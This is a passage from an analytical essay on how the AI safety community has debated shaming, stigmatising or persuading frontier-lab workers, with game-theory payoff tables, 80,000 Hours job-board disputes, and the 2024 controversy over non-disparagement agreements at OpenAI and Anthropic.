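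To compare these effects, suppose each employee's work adds one unit of harm and each cautious employee prevents *k* units, for instance by persuading managers to postpone an unsafe release. The lab's total harm is 100 − 30*k* before the campaign. Afterwards it is 75 − 12*k* if the vacancies stay empty and 100 − 14.5*k* if the lab fills them all. Shaming therefore makes the lab more harmful for any *k* above zero if the lab fills every vacancy, but only for *k* above 25/18 (about 1.4) if it fills none.

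| Share of vacancies filled | Shaming makes the lab more harmful if *k* is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 |

Well-funded labs can fill most ordinary jobs, so the lower rows are probably more realistic for ordinary staff. The selection argument then works if cautious staff have even a little influence. Some may have a lot, since one person who stops a bad release could offset the work of dozens of colleagues. But *k* could be negative. Christiano had worried about providing social cover for irresponsible projects, and if cautious staff mainly reassure regulators and the public, the lab becomes less harmful when they leave.

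The result also depends heavily on the assumption that cautious staff leave at six times the rate of their colleagues. If a quarter of each group left, the lab would still lose 25 people, but its cautious share would stay at 30%. The assumption is plausible because cautious staff are more likely to care what the safety community thinks of them. But those who took the job to reduce risk also have a reason to put up with disapproval, unlike engineers who came for the salary. Neither Alexander nor agrippa had figures for who would leave.

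The example also omits what the 18 cautious people do after they leave. If they do safety research elsewhere, they recover some of the lost benefit. But they could also start another frontier lab, as the OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic did, and add a competitor to the race.

### Can a careful company keep its lead?

Alexander soon had doubts about protecting the leaders. In early 2023 OpenAI published a statement of its plans for AGI, promising more caution as the danger grew. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but operating as a normal oil company until then.

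He guessed at the reasoning behind OpenAI's position. If "the good people" are two years ahead of "the bad people," they can pause for two years at some point without losing the lead. A pause now would let alignment researchers study how to stop a chatbot from saying bad words, while a pause just before dangerous AI arrives would let them study how to stop an AI from inventing superweapons. The later pause is more useful, so the good people should go at full speed until then.

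Alexander thought the plan made sense only if a company could gain a lead and keep it, and he saw little sign of that. DeepMind had believed it was building a lead, but OpenAI had caught up. A few months after OpenAI released its GPT language model, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models, and small startups soon matched OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. He thought this research had moved everyone forward together and used up time that alignment researchers needed. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their predicted date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected they had overreacted.

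If he was right, the argument against shaming is weaker. Protecting a leading company achieves less when its rivals are only months behind, and slowing that company may also slow those that copy its work. Shaming would still affect the lab's own staff.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns DeepMind, have remained among the leading developers since 2022. The group behind them has changed much more. Meta, formerly Facebook, is still there, but Salesforce never became a serious contender. Elon Musk's xAI has joined, and so have Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release models that anyone can download.

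There was no shaming campaign on the scale Alexander had in mind, so this history can't show whether one would have put another company in the lead. His argument depends on how careful that company would be, and the history suggests how hard it is to predict which company would take over.

### Grace's answer on racing

Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop and what it might do. Her long reply, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), appeared in December and addressed three worries from Alexander's essay: that the safety side would lose an arms race, that coordinating the whole world is too hard, and that pushing for slower progress would betray friends at the labs. She questioned whether racing to stay ahead of the others made sense in the first place, though she did not deny that criticism would discourage the friendliest companies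 most.

In an ordinary arms race, she wrote, a side that builds weapons loses one unit by doing so, and the side with more weapons takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then changed the game so that if anyone builds, everyone is destroyed and loses ten units. Nobody who understands that game wants to build, even if the other side does. In a third version, building brings a 50% chance of destruction, and if everyone survives, the ordinary arms race resumes.

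Her rules give these average results for one side:

| Game | Other side holds back: build / hold back | Other side builds: build / hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 / 0 | −1 / −10 |
| Certain destruction | −11 / 0 | −11 / −10 |
| 50% chance of destruction | −1 / 0 | −6 / −10 |

In the last game, each side's best choice is to do whatever the other does, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to stop.

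Under Grace's payoffs, the kind of game depends on *p*, the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which beats holding back only when *p* is below 45%. If the other side is already building, joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90%. Grace stressed that she had made up the payoffs and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of research. If extinction meant losing 100 units instead of ten, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%.

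These games show that a race isn't inevitable, but they don't fully resolve Alexander's worry about Facebook. Companies act on the risk they believe in. If Zuckerberg thinks AI will be fine, he sees an ordinary arms race in which he should build. A more worried rival who knows this may do better by building too. Grace wrote that it might not make sense to hold back when you know your opponent is mistaken and racing anyway, and that restraint looked better when combined with talking to the other side. Persuading the less careful companies that the danger is real would therefore do more than protecting the careful ones from criticism.

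She also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is more likely than you to mishandle a good outcome. If you work only on safety, your chance of finishing first drops from 50% to zero. Working only on safety is still the best choice, because the rival gets half the benefit of your safety work, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than winning without having done that work.

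The 50% figure is crucial. Alexander would probably have disputed it, because he doubted that Facebook would use alignment methods at all. A company has a commercial reason to copy methods that make its AI models follow instructions, but less reason to copy those that only delay a release. Grace admitted that her own models were probably not very good, and claimed only that reasonable assumptions could support going either faster or slower.

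She also argued that it is pointless for a careful company to win if it doesn't know how to make its AI safe enough for people to survive. Alexander had counted OpenAI's willingness to try half-finished methods as a real advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how often such methods work, and it is close to worthless if they almost never do, so people who are very pessimistic about alignment have less reason to worry about which companies they offend.

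Grace thought coordination could be less ambitious than people imagined. Society had slowed plenty of valuable technologies over safety or ethics, including human cloning and nuclear energy, often without a treaty. She noted that social punishment can spread a norm well beyond the people who agree with the reasons for it, because others start to fear being punished if they don't join in. This disapproval might eventually reach engineers at companies with no ties to the safety community, which would weaken the selection argument. But it would have to come from the public or the whole profession. Disapproval from a few effective altruists would still mostly affect the companies where their friends work.

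### Whether criticism betrays friends at the labs

Grace objected most strongly to the word "defecting," which in game theory means breaking off cooperation for one's own advantage. She argued that pushing for caution is a way of cooperating with AI researchers, since most of them don't want to destroy the world and many agree that AI might do it. In surveys she cited, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. She also denied that demanding caution violates researchers' moral rights, because they have no right to endanger the world. If safety people keep quiet about what they want while capabilities people keep building dangerous systems, only the safety people are making concessions.

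Grace accepted that the labs might still retaliate, but she wanted people to say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect," because the second phrase makes the safety side sound dishonourable. She also thought the language of betrayal could do harm by itself. If someone describes every evening with friends as cheating on their partner, she argued, the partner may be hurt by something innocent.

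This answers Alexander's moral language better than it answers his forecast. A lab that withdraws access to its models does the same damage whether or not it was right to feel betrayed. Grace replied to the forecast by saying that people outside the safety community could put pressure on the labs. She complained that writers asked what "we" should do without saying who "we" were, and usually meant the safety community or the United States. If open criticism would spoil safety researchers' relations with the labs, people with no such relations could criticise the labs instead.

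A division of labour like that could preserve the safety teams and still put pressure on the companies. It would be hard to maintain among people who socialise together, since a lab may not distinguish between a safety researcher and a friend of theirs who campaigns against it. But many people with an interest in the outcome are outside that social circle.

Grace wanted people to consider many ways of slowing AI, from shared precautions at the labs to public reproof and efforts to stigmatize risky work. She tentatively thought some were worth trying, though she had no strong opinion about any particular one. She was sceptical about inside influence, because if superhuman AI is likely to have goals that nobody intended, the good intentions of whoever turns it on will matter very little. Still, she wrote that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try."

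### Shared aims and shared membership

Alexander had explained the mixed community by its history and the advantages of an alliance. In 2023, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gave another reason, that the two groups want the same future. Both think humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to align AGI with human values.

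Oil companies and most environmentalists have no such agreement. The post distinguishes environmentalists who want less economic activity from those who want abundant energy from other sources, such as solar or nuclear power. A smaller group accepts fossil fuels and tries to make them cleaner, for instance by building pipelines less likely to leak. Members of this group might well go to parties with oil executives, and one might found a fracking company. AI Impacts compared AI safety researchers to this smaller group, and found it unsurprising that safety researchers so often join or start capabilities companies.

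The comparison does more to explain why the groups mix than to show that they should. One argument for mixing is that people who share a goal but disagree about a technical question have a good chance of persuading each other with evidence. Another is that excluding someone for being more optimistic about alignment would punish them for what is at worst an honest mistake. But agrippa objected to what people do, and a shared goal doesn't make an action safe. A doctor can refuse to work with a colleague who skips safety trials, even if both want to cure the same disease.

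The people at risk also include billions who never agreed to the goal. According to the post, the public holds much more varied views on whether humanity should aim for utopia, or use AGI to get there. Sharing the goal may even make safety researchers too lenient. Grace listed the hope of reaching a wonderful future before one dies among the less admirable motives for not slowing AI. That hope could tempt people to gamble on fast progress, and researchers who feel the same temptation may be slow to condemn a friend who does so.

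*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* called for more people who want space travel, long lives or an end to disease and who ask whether AGI is the best way to get them. One reader who replied went further and called AGI a trap that never goes well. The reader opposed drastic cuts in energy use because billions of people now depend on it, but thought the world wasn't yet so dependent on AI and could still refuse it. People with this view don't share the aim that supposedly holds the community together, although many worry about the same catastrophe.

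By March 2023 some effective altruists wanted more distance from the AI companies without giving up the aim. In a reply to *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (Akash, 2023), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that effective altruists might have to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry." He thought they should treat companies that weren't taking the danger seriously as the real existential risks. They could do so and still argue with the companies' staff, since a forum or a seminar needs little more than a common subject. But helping someone get a job at a lab, or admiring them for taking it, requires some confidence in what the lab is doing.

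## Late 2022 and 2023: Calls for moral stigma and the case for persuasion

In May 2023, soon after writing that effective altruists might need more distance from the AI industry, Miller described much broader disapproval. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (Miller, 2023) was his entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest on the probability of AGI by 2043. He thought most forecasters considered the technical difficulty and assumed that talent and money would keep arriving. He expected public anger to cut off much of both.

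In the essay, Miller predicts a backlash but takes no position on whether it would be good. He told a reader, however, that he would probably end up recommending one because it could work faster than any formal regulation, and he later recommended one.

### How a taboo would reach the labs

Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, starts from the observation that people tend to treat harmful things as evil, which limits their spread. Generations of films and novels have already made the public uneasy about AI, so he thought a few vivid harms would be enough to turn that unease into condemnation. His main candidates were mass unemployment, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and killings carried out with drones or hacked cars. Lawyers and engineers who had lost their jobs would have the education and time to organise a movement. He expected unemployment to provoke a backlash within 5 to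 20 years.

In Miller's scenario, AI researchers would feel the stigma first. He imagined parents disowning them, spouses divorcing them and landlords refusing to rent to them. Young people would choose other careers, and many researchers would leave for fields such as cybersecurity or video games, which also pay well and wouldn't make their families ashamed.

Investors would pull out next, since many already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling. Disgust spreads by association, so a large company that owned a stigmatized lab would lose shareholders too, until it sold the lab or shut it down. Suppliers, from chipmakers and banks to caterers, might also pull out.

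Laws would follow the stigma. After the First World War, public horror at mustard gas made it fairly easy to agree to ban chemical weapons, and moral rejection of human cloning in the 1990s made it easy to ban. Many American states legalized cannabis after the stigma against it wore off. A taboo would also help enforce a law, because people who thought AGI was evil would report colleagues who were building it.

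Miller also claimed that political hostility had held back whole fields of research, including intelligence research, behaviour genetics and his own field. These are weaker precedents for AI than they look. One reader objected that behaviour genetics is a niche subject with little funding. Another thought human cloning was the closest precedent, but its benefits were uncertain and it needed specialised technology, whereas the computing power AI uses is in demand across the economy. In the weapons and cloning cases, the effects of disapproval are also hard to separate from those of the bans.

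### Whose disapproval, and how much money

Critics had told agrippa that the safety community was too small to ostracize anybody effectively. Miller's theory avoids this objection because the condemnation comes from parents, friends and neighbours. Alexander had feared that stigma would fall mainly on the most careful companies, but this condemnation would reach an engineer at Meta as easily as one at Anthropic. However, someone would first have to convince the public. Miller thought a few million influential and committed people could do it, but admitted he was very unsure whether moral instincts that work in small groups could be organised across the world.

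The theory also depends on researchers minding condemnation. Miller thought they would mind a great deal, since they were used to prestige and had never had to cope with contempt. He contrasted them with scientists in controversial fields, where decades of hostility had selected for stubborn people. The same selection could weaken the effect of stigma in AI over time, because the researchers who care most about other people's opinions would leave first and the field would gradually fill with people who care less.

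A rough calculation, using illustrative figures that are not Miller's, shows why it matters how widely the disapproval is shared. Suppose a researcher would give up $200,000 a year to avoid the contempt of everyone they care about, and that this amount is proportional to the number of those people who condemn them. If a tenth do, a lab can compensate the researcher with a modest raise of $20,000 a year. If 80% do, the raise would have to be $160,000, and few employers outside AI's richest companies could pay that much more to everyone on the payroll.

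*Risk of AI deceleration*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, was written after an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In the comments, Miller and a sceptic debated whether stigma could hinder AI. The sceptic thought that only a taboo as strong as the one against incest would seriously do so, because large communities would carry on under anything weaker. Pornography, for instance, makes a fortune despite being stigmatized. Miller replied that a small crew can film pornography with a few thousand dollars of equipment, while AI takes tens of millions of dollars, skilled developers and rented computing power, so more people could refuse to help. Another participant brought up cybercrime, which needs more skill than pornography and carries more stigma, yet flourishes where governments tolerate it.

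Miller was right that an expensive project depends on more people's cooperation. But companies that can afford such a project can also pay extra for that cooperation, and a government that wants the technology can protect those companies. One reader of Miller's essay expected at least one country to treat AGI as a matter of national security. Miller answered that the United States was the only significant developer. That answer is much weaker now that Chinese companies are among the leading developers.

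*Risk of AI deceleration* also warned that restrictions would change where AI progress happens and who controls it without slowing it, because governments would continue in secret. Its warning was about regulation, but the sceptic similarly argued that stigma would leave decisions to people who are comfortable working in secret. This is the same selection problem as in the imaginary lab with 100 staff, but across a whole industry.

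The public might also blame the wrong people. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum expected people to condemn whoever made the killer drones, and respectable AI companies to join in. On LessWrong, a more sympathetic reader noted that Miller's triggers were mostly misuses of narrow AI, which isn't the main source of danger, and doubted that outrage would lead to well-aimed measures. This reader still thought that morality was already slowing AI a little, because many bright effective altruists and rationalists would be working on capabilities if they didn't believe that AI could cause human extinction. If that is true, it supports persuasion more than stigma, since those people stayed out because they were convinced, without anyone threatening them with the loss of their friends.

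Miller told a supporter that the movement would need enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not so much that researchers got hurt. The supporter also wanted the movement to stay peaceful, but doubted that anyone could control a taboo that precisely.

### Milder requests

A much more modest proposal, posted on LessWrong in late 2022, was for researchers to frown on groups that massively scale up AI systems with little regard for safety. Changing a culture takes fewer resources than lobbying governments, and the culture of a small research field can change quickly. The proposal also focuses on training extremely large models, which is fairly visible and easier to identify than capabilities research in general.

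A critic replied that companies build large models because customers want them, so disapproving of researchers would do little unless people also disapproved of the customers. The author conceded that disapproval couldn't fully overcome economic pressure but thought it could still slow AI development. Their "wild guess" was that if about 20% of researchers at the major AI companies refused to do this work, advanced AI might be delayed by five years.

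That guess is probably too hopeful. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers and nobody replaces those who refuse, work that would have taken *T* years takes *T*/(1 − *f*) when a share *f* of them refuse. With 20% refusing, the delay is five years only if advanced AI was 20 years away. If it was ten years away, the delay is two and a half years, and a five-year delay would require a third of researchers to refuse. The critic expected anything short of a total freeze to delay progress by no more than a couple of months, because so many approaches to AI were working that Meta, OpenAI or Baidu would pick up whatever Google dropped.

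In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. *Request* (Soares, 2023) calls this work "highly anti-social" and addresses those who do it directly and for its own sake. Soares exempted alignment researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a regrettable side effect. He wasn't asking for a permanent halt, since he thought humanity should build AGI eventually, once it understood what it was doing. He suggested that capabilities researchers try to work out how modern AI systems function, ideally with colleagues who had promised not to use the results to push the frontier.

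One reader complained that the exemption made the request pointless, because every reader would decide that their own contribution was a regrettable side effect. Soares accepted that some people would rationalise this way, but he thought it was worth asking the many others who advance capabilities openly and think it's a good thing.

A job hunter who had been struggling to find work in AI safety asked whether the request covered building web pages for OpenAI, building infrastructure for a weaker and perhaps more careful company, working for a hedge fund that invests in AI, or taking an ordinary engineering job at Google. One reader advised working on applications of existing AI, but not working for a company that was advancing the frontier, even on web pages or infrastructure. That rule is easy to follow, but it is harsher on a web developer at a frontier lab than on someone whose product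 brings the same lab revenue.

Another reader thought the job hunter's trouble showed that safety organisations should hire far more people, if only to keep them out of capabilities work. Someone replied, warning that this would reward threats to join a lab. If seeming likely to join OpenAI were the surest way to get a safety salary, they argued, more people would prepare to go there. They expected this to happen, based on conversations with people in the field, and preferred better support for students and independent researchers. The first reader suggested paying slightly less than people could earn elsewhere, and doubted that many capable programmers would bother to exploit such a policy.

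Lower pay would discourage bluffing, but it would also be less likely to attract the people the labs want most. Even without bluffing, an organisation could hire people who wouldn't have gone to a lab. If it hires 100 people and only 40 of them would have gone, it pays two and a half salaries for each person it keeps out. That may still be worthwhile if all 100 do useful safety research, but then there is less need to justify hiring them by what they might have done otherwise.

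### Capabilities researchers as future allies

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AGI safety, thought that confronting capabilities researchers was worse than useless. In his view, a researcher who hears that they are hastening the apocalypse will probably tell the speaker to go away. When somebody later brings a better version of the argument, the researcher will think they have already heard it and that it was stupid, so they will pay less attention.

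Byrnes wanted safety advocates to treat these researchers as future allies and win them over with patient explanation. If he had a magic wand, he might make the top AGI researchers stop, at least until safety research had made more progress, but he didn't think people should try to make them stop. He preferred to teach, to argue in good faith when the subject came up, and to keep doing research that might make the case for danger more rigorous. He pointed out that some reasonable people had considered all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10%. He also worried that a movement that sabotages its enemies would attract the wrong members.

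Byrnes thought it was fine to be more direct with people who already believe that AGI may cause a catastrophe. They have accepted the argument, so there is less danger of putting them off it. This exception matters for the dispute over charity because agrippa was complaining about people inside the community, while Byrnes's gentleness was mainly for people new to the argument.

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, a behavioural scientist had proposed doing this kind of persuasion on a large scale. The plan was to recruit capabilities researchers into safety through one-to-one conversations, refine the approach through trial and error, and have each newcomer mentor others. It would also use status, though as a reward. Working for an oil company pays well but carries little prestige, and the scientist hoped to create a similar prestige gap between safety and capabilities research by offering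 safety researchers fellowships, retreats and well-attended conferences.

The most detailed reply advised strongly against the plan. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019, and the field included hundreds of thousands of people, counting engineers. Talking to them all would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours. Researchers might also find an organised campaign of private conversations weird, or even unethical, and some reckless listeners might conclude only that AGI was worth racing for.

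A collaborator on the plan answered that fewer than 1,000 people were pushing general capabilities forward. Ten hours of conversation with each would take at most about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person. If the collaborator was right about the number, time is not the main obstacle. The harder problem is persuading these people, since several prominent researchers remained unconvinced after spending, by the critic's guess, dozens of hours on these arguments.

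The critic also argued that the plan would help mainly by adding safety researchers and would barely slow capabilities. This follows if each doubling of effort in a field produces about the same amount of progress. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and 100 switch from capabilities to safety. Safety effort doubles, while capabilities effort falls by 1%, or about a seventieth of a doubling. Even if only 1,000 capabilities researchers matter, the gain to safety is still six or seven times as large as the loss to capabilities. A student who goes straight into safety provides nearly all of the same benefit and is easier to convince.

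Safety organisations would also have struggled to take in many people who were persuaded. The collaborator recalled that one training programme had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants and another had accepted 40 of 200. According to the proposal, one-to-one conversations seemed to be working best so far, but it did not give the number of people who had changed jobs. Byrnes mentioned only one conversation, on a chat server for AI researchers, that had apparently gone well, probably because the listeners already took the danger seriously. Advocates of persuasion therefore had no better evidence than advocates of stigma, though persuasion does less damage when it fails.

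### Ngo's two scenarios

Ngo, who had argued for charity in a 2022 exchange with agrippa, considered how campaigning would affect the safety community in the 2023 debate over pausing AI, and described two ways the community might develop. A reader suggested he disclose that he worked at OpenAI, and he did so within an hour. The reader recalled thinking much better of advertising after joining Google, and slowly becoming cynical again after leaving.

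In Ngo's first scenario, the safety community knows more about the latest AI systems than anyone else and feels like early hacker culture. Young researchers build demonstrations together, absorb the main ideas about alignment as background knowledge, and develop intuitions that lead to good research. When the public eventually demands regulation, plenty of competent people are ready to join the new institutions and make them work.

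In the second, the community comes to resemble environmentalism, reaching more people but alienating many of the most competent researchers. Members exaggerate the risks of current models to win support, and regard anyone who isn't depressed as not taking the danger seriously. They obstruct useful alignment research because it might speed up AI or give the labs good publicity, just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The regulations they win are full of loopholes. Someone had already told a friend of Ngo's that he was "worse than Hitler," and some people were hesitating to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem.

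Ngo admitted he was caricaturing both. He also wanted AI to develop more slowly and thought public campaigning could be valuable, but he asked campaigners to consider its effect on the community's culture.

He acknowledged that his readers mostly disagreed with him. One reversed his two scenarios, suggesting that the technical community might make slow progress on alignment, fail to prevent a disaster, and draw talented people into capabilities work. The protest movement, meanwhile, might build a broad coalition, win national laws and international cooperation, and move hundreds of billions of dollars, as environmentalists have for clean energy. Another called the choice false because people could agree with activists where they were right and disagree where they were wrong. A third pointed out that campaigning can also be enjoyable and intellectually interesting.

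Ngo replied that money does less for alignment than for renewable energy, because it is harder to tell whether alignment research is succeeding, the field is less short of funds, and the systems it studies change faster. So trading technical understanding for political success might serve the AI safety movement worse than it served environmentalists. This is a reasonable point about research funding, but it doesn't address the laws. A regulation that makes a lab delay a release can help even if nobody has yet worked out how to align the model.

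Ngo also compared safety people who refuse to use ChatGPT to hackers boycotting computers. A reader who was hesitating to pay for it answered that researchers should obviously use the latest models, but that most people aren't researchers and may reasonably not want to fund the company that had accelerated the race. The reader also cited research suggesting that radical protest can draw people towards a cause. Ngo agreed about the general public, but feared that people in the safety community would get into the habit of refusing things to show their virtue, whether or not it did any good.

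His two scenarios are most useful as a warning about driving researchers away. Insults like the one his friend received probably do this, and the community then loses those researchers' technical knowledge. But people can campaign for a law without insulting engineers, and people in a technical culture that welcomes everybody who likes the models may be slow to object when their friends build something dangerous.

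### The case for staying in the field

The LessWrong user 307th went further than Ngo in October 2023, arguing in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* that people worried about AI do harm by withdrawing from capabilities work. 307th's main reason was that advancing the field gives people credibility. Politicians and journalists listen to Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio about the dangers of AI because both spent decades publishing research that advanced it. If worried students stay away, the next generation of professors will be people who aren't worried.

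307th thought the same was true of company leaders. By default, the head of a leading AI company would tell the public that the risk was science fiction. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, had instead said it was real, and people who campaigned against their companies regularly quoted them.

For the sake of argument, 307th accepted nearly all of the other side's claims: that alignment would take decades, that theorists could do it without access to the labs' models, and that any company would use the solution once somebody published it. 307th also accepted that superintelligence was imminent, that the three labs had brought it one to five years closer, and that the best hope was a total stop, which none of their leaders supported. Even then, 307th thought that the three men had improved humanity's chances, because their public admission of the danger made a total stop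 more likely.

But 307th also named ways the argument could fail. If a total stop is impossible, making one more likely has no value, and the lost years bring no benefit. The labs also do net harm if alignment researchers would have finished in time without them. Neither position is strange, and 307th held the first, so he or she relied on other beliefs, mainly that alignment wouldn't be very hard and that careful teams would probably manage it.

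The credibility argument also applies to far fewer people than it seems to, namely chief executives and famous professors whose warnings reach the public. An engineer who worries only in private adds no credibility to the warning, and may not be free to speak about the employer. Russell and Bengio earned their authority at universities, so a person can become a credible critic without helping a frontier lab build its next model.

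The argument is stronger as a reply to people who think enough individual refusals would stop AI. Many developers don't believe in the danger, and 307th expected them to continue whatever the worried minority did, so refusals could at most delay it. 307th thought fear made people count the harms of capabilities work and doubt its benefits, even when both were equally speculative, though a well-paid job offer can have the opposite effect.

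## 2024: Job boards, secrecy agreements and conditions for good standing

agrippa had complained in 2022 that 80,000 Hours advertised ordinary posts at OpenAI. By 2024, complaints like this had moved the dispute from how people behave at parties to how institutions steer careers. A host who leaves an engineer off a guest list affects one evening. A careers organisation affects who takes the job in the first place, and critics can ask its staff to change a policy.

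80,000 Hours' job board lists vacancies from many employers. Staff check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take suggestions from experts and the public, then review what they find. They include a role if it could help someone work on one of the problems 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or build "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that will be useful later. Under the second criterion, the board can include jobs that do little good themselves.

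Readers of a listing know that somebody picked the job from a much larger pool on behalf of an organisation that exists to help people do good. Text at the top of the board described the jobs as handpicked for tackling the world's most pressing problems. Readers can easily extend that approval from the job to the employer, especially if they never open the longer articles about the risks.

### Ellen's complaint

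In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, emailed 80,000 Hours about its listings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some had no obvious connection with safety, such as an IT support job at OpenAI and a product manager's job at Anthropic. Ellen also wanted a warning on the listings, guessing that more than half of the job board's readers knew little about the companies' history. 80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job, whose current posting looked more focused on capabilities than the original, and kept most of the others.

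In February 2024, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) argued publicly that even the safety jobs do harm. According to Ellen, safety researchers can't keep up with engineers who are making models bigger and connecting them to more systems, and methods for inspecting and controlling a model also make it a better product. Ellen added that managers under competitive pressure can order staff to do work they never signed up for. The last charge was safety-washing, meaning that a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win customers.

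Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that the main reason for listing jobs at labs, even ones outside safety, was that they could be the best career step for some readers. Ellen doubted that many applicants read Hilton's long article first, and suggested linking to its advice on reducing the downsides just above the button that led to the vacancy.

When one reader raised the replacement argument, Ellen answered that it applies only to one individual's choice. She said that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would notice that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. This answer works better for a job board than for a single applicant, because a board influences many people at once.

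80,000 Hours doesn't rely on the replacement argument either. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably achieve less. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent. The guide adds that if you believe the work is harmful, there is a common-sense moral case for refusing it even if somebody else would do it.

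### Eleven anonymous opinions

Hilton also cited 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which collects answers on whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought would be best informed, knowing that their views varied, and 11 replied. It published no tally, and some answers are hard to classify. On a rough count, three were against, one advised scepticism by default, five said it depended on the role or the person, and two were broadly in favour.

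One opponent imagined that humanity lasts five years after inventing AGI, and that an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study or ten years with one. If researchers work at a steady pace, they can solve only half of the problem in five years with AGI, so they need to spend ten years on the other half before it arrives. Faster capabilities research leaves less time for that work. Another opponent thought a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps in two ways, by speeding up safety work and slowing capabilities work. The third objected most to publishing advances and attracting newcomers to the field, and would accept a job at a company that kept its research closed and stayed behind the frontier.

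One of the two people in favour argued that one more author adds only 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 attended NeurIPS in 2021. An opponent had already argued that the best researchers each make a large share of progress on their own. Both can be right, because an exceptional researcher can contribute far more than the average author.

The experts who gave conditional answers disagreed about the conditions. One expert approved of junior technical jobs, where a person learns a lot and contributes little, but not of raising money or generating hype for a lab. Another thought that lobbying a lab from the inside could justify a senior job but not a junior one. A third cared most about trust between the major labs, and thought a job in capabilities would be justified if the employee could honestly lower, by one percentage point, one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray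 it.

Several also warned that people's views change to match those of their colleagues. One expert could imagine somebody joining a lab to learn, making friends there, and coming to think the risk overblown without hearing a good argument for that view. This expert supported learning through a capabilities job only if the person kept friends who worried about AI and kept reading about the risk. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice in its guide. If the safety community shuns lab employees, those who stay lose this protection and are left with the colleagues most likely to change their minds.

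The count is weak evidence of expert opinion in general, because 80,000 Hours chose the experts and half of them didn't answer. Ellen had urged 80,000 Hours to be wary of advice from researchers whom technology companies pay or fund. The answers are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of the 11 received such pay or funding.

### When silence stopped being reassuring

In May 2024 it became public that some former OpenAI staff had not been free to raise the alarm about the company. This weakened one argument for extending good faith to the labs, that staff came and went without doing so. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, OpenAI had until then used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and those who criticised the company afterwards risked losing their equity. The agreements also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreements existed.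 OpenAI stopped the practice after a public outcry.

Such agreements make silence weaker evidence that a lab is careful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a person leaving has a 90% chance of staying silent if the lab is careful and a 40% chance if it is careless. If three people leave independently and none of them speaks, the outsider should be 92% confident that the lab is careful. But if 80% of leavers have signed an agreement that guarantees their silence, the chances of silence rise to 98% and 88%. Three silent departures should then raise the outsider's confidence only to 58%, though an outsider who doesn't know about the agreements will still arrive at 92%.

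The secrecy therefore did harm of its own, because once people knew that such agreements could be hidden, they had less reason to be reassured by silence at any lab, including labs that had never used them.

Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that he knew from private information that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which the company had withheld equity someone had already earned, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

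Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had never tied these agreements to equity of that kind. McCandlish said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had since decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

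Habryka disputed the word "unclear", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade signers from mentioning them. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 confirmed this from their own agreement, though they thought Anthropic hadn't acted all that badly. Anthropic had since released them from it completely. Anthropic then said it wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements. Another former employee, who left in June 2023, had never been offered one.

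A startup founder defended Anthropic by saying that both clauses were standard. The founder had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and each template contained both clauses. Companies use them to avoid public quarrels with people they have dismissed and to keep the terms of severance private. Someone who refused to sign would usually lose a few weeks' or months' extra pay, whereas people at OpenAI had feared losing equity they had already earned.

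The defence makes bad intent at Anthropic less likely, and the difference in money is real. But a former employee's silence is equally hard for an outsider to interpret whether the clause was copied from a template or included deliberately. Another critic asked why Anthropic hadn't disclosed its own agreements when the OpenAI story broke, instead of waiting for Habryka to bring them up.

### The call to remove OpenAI

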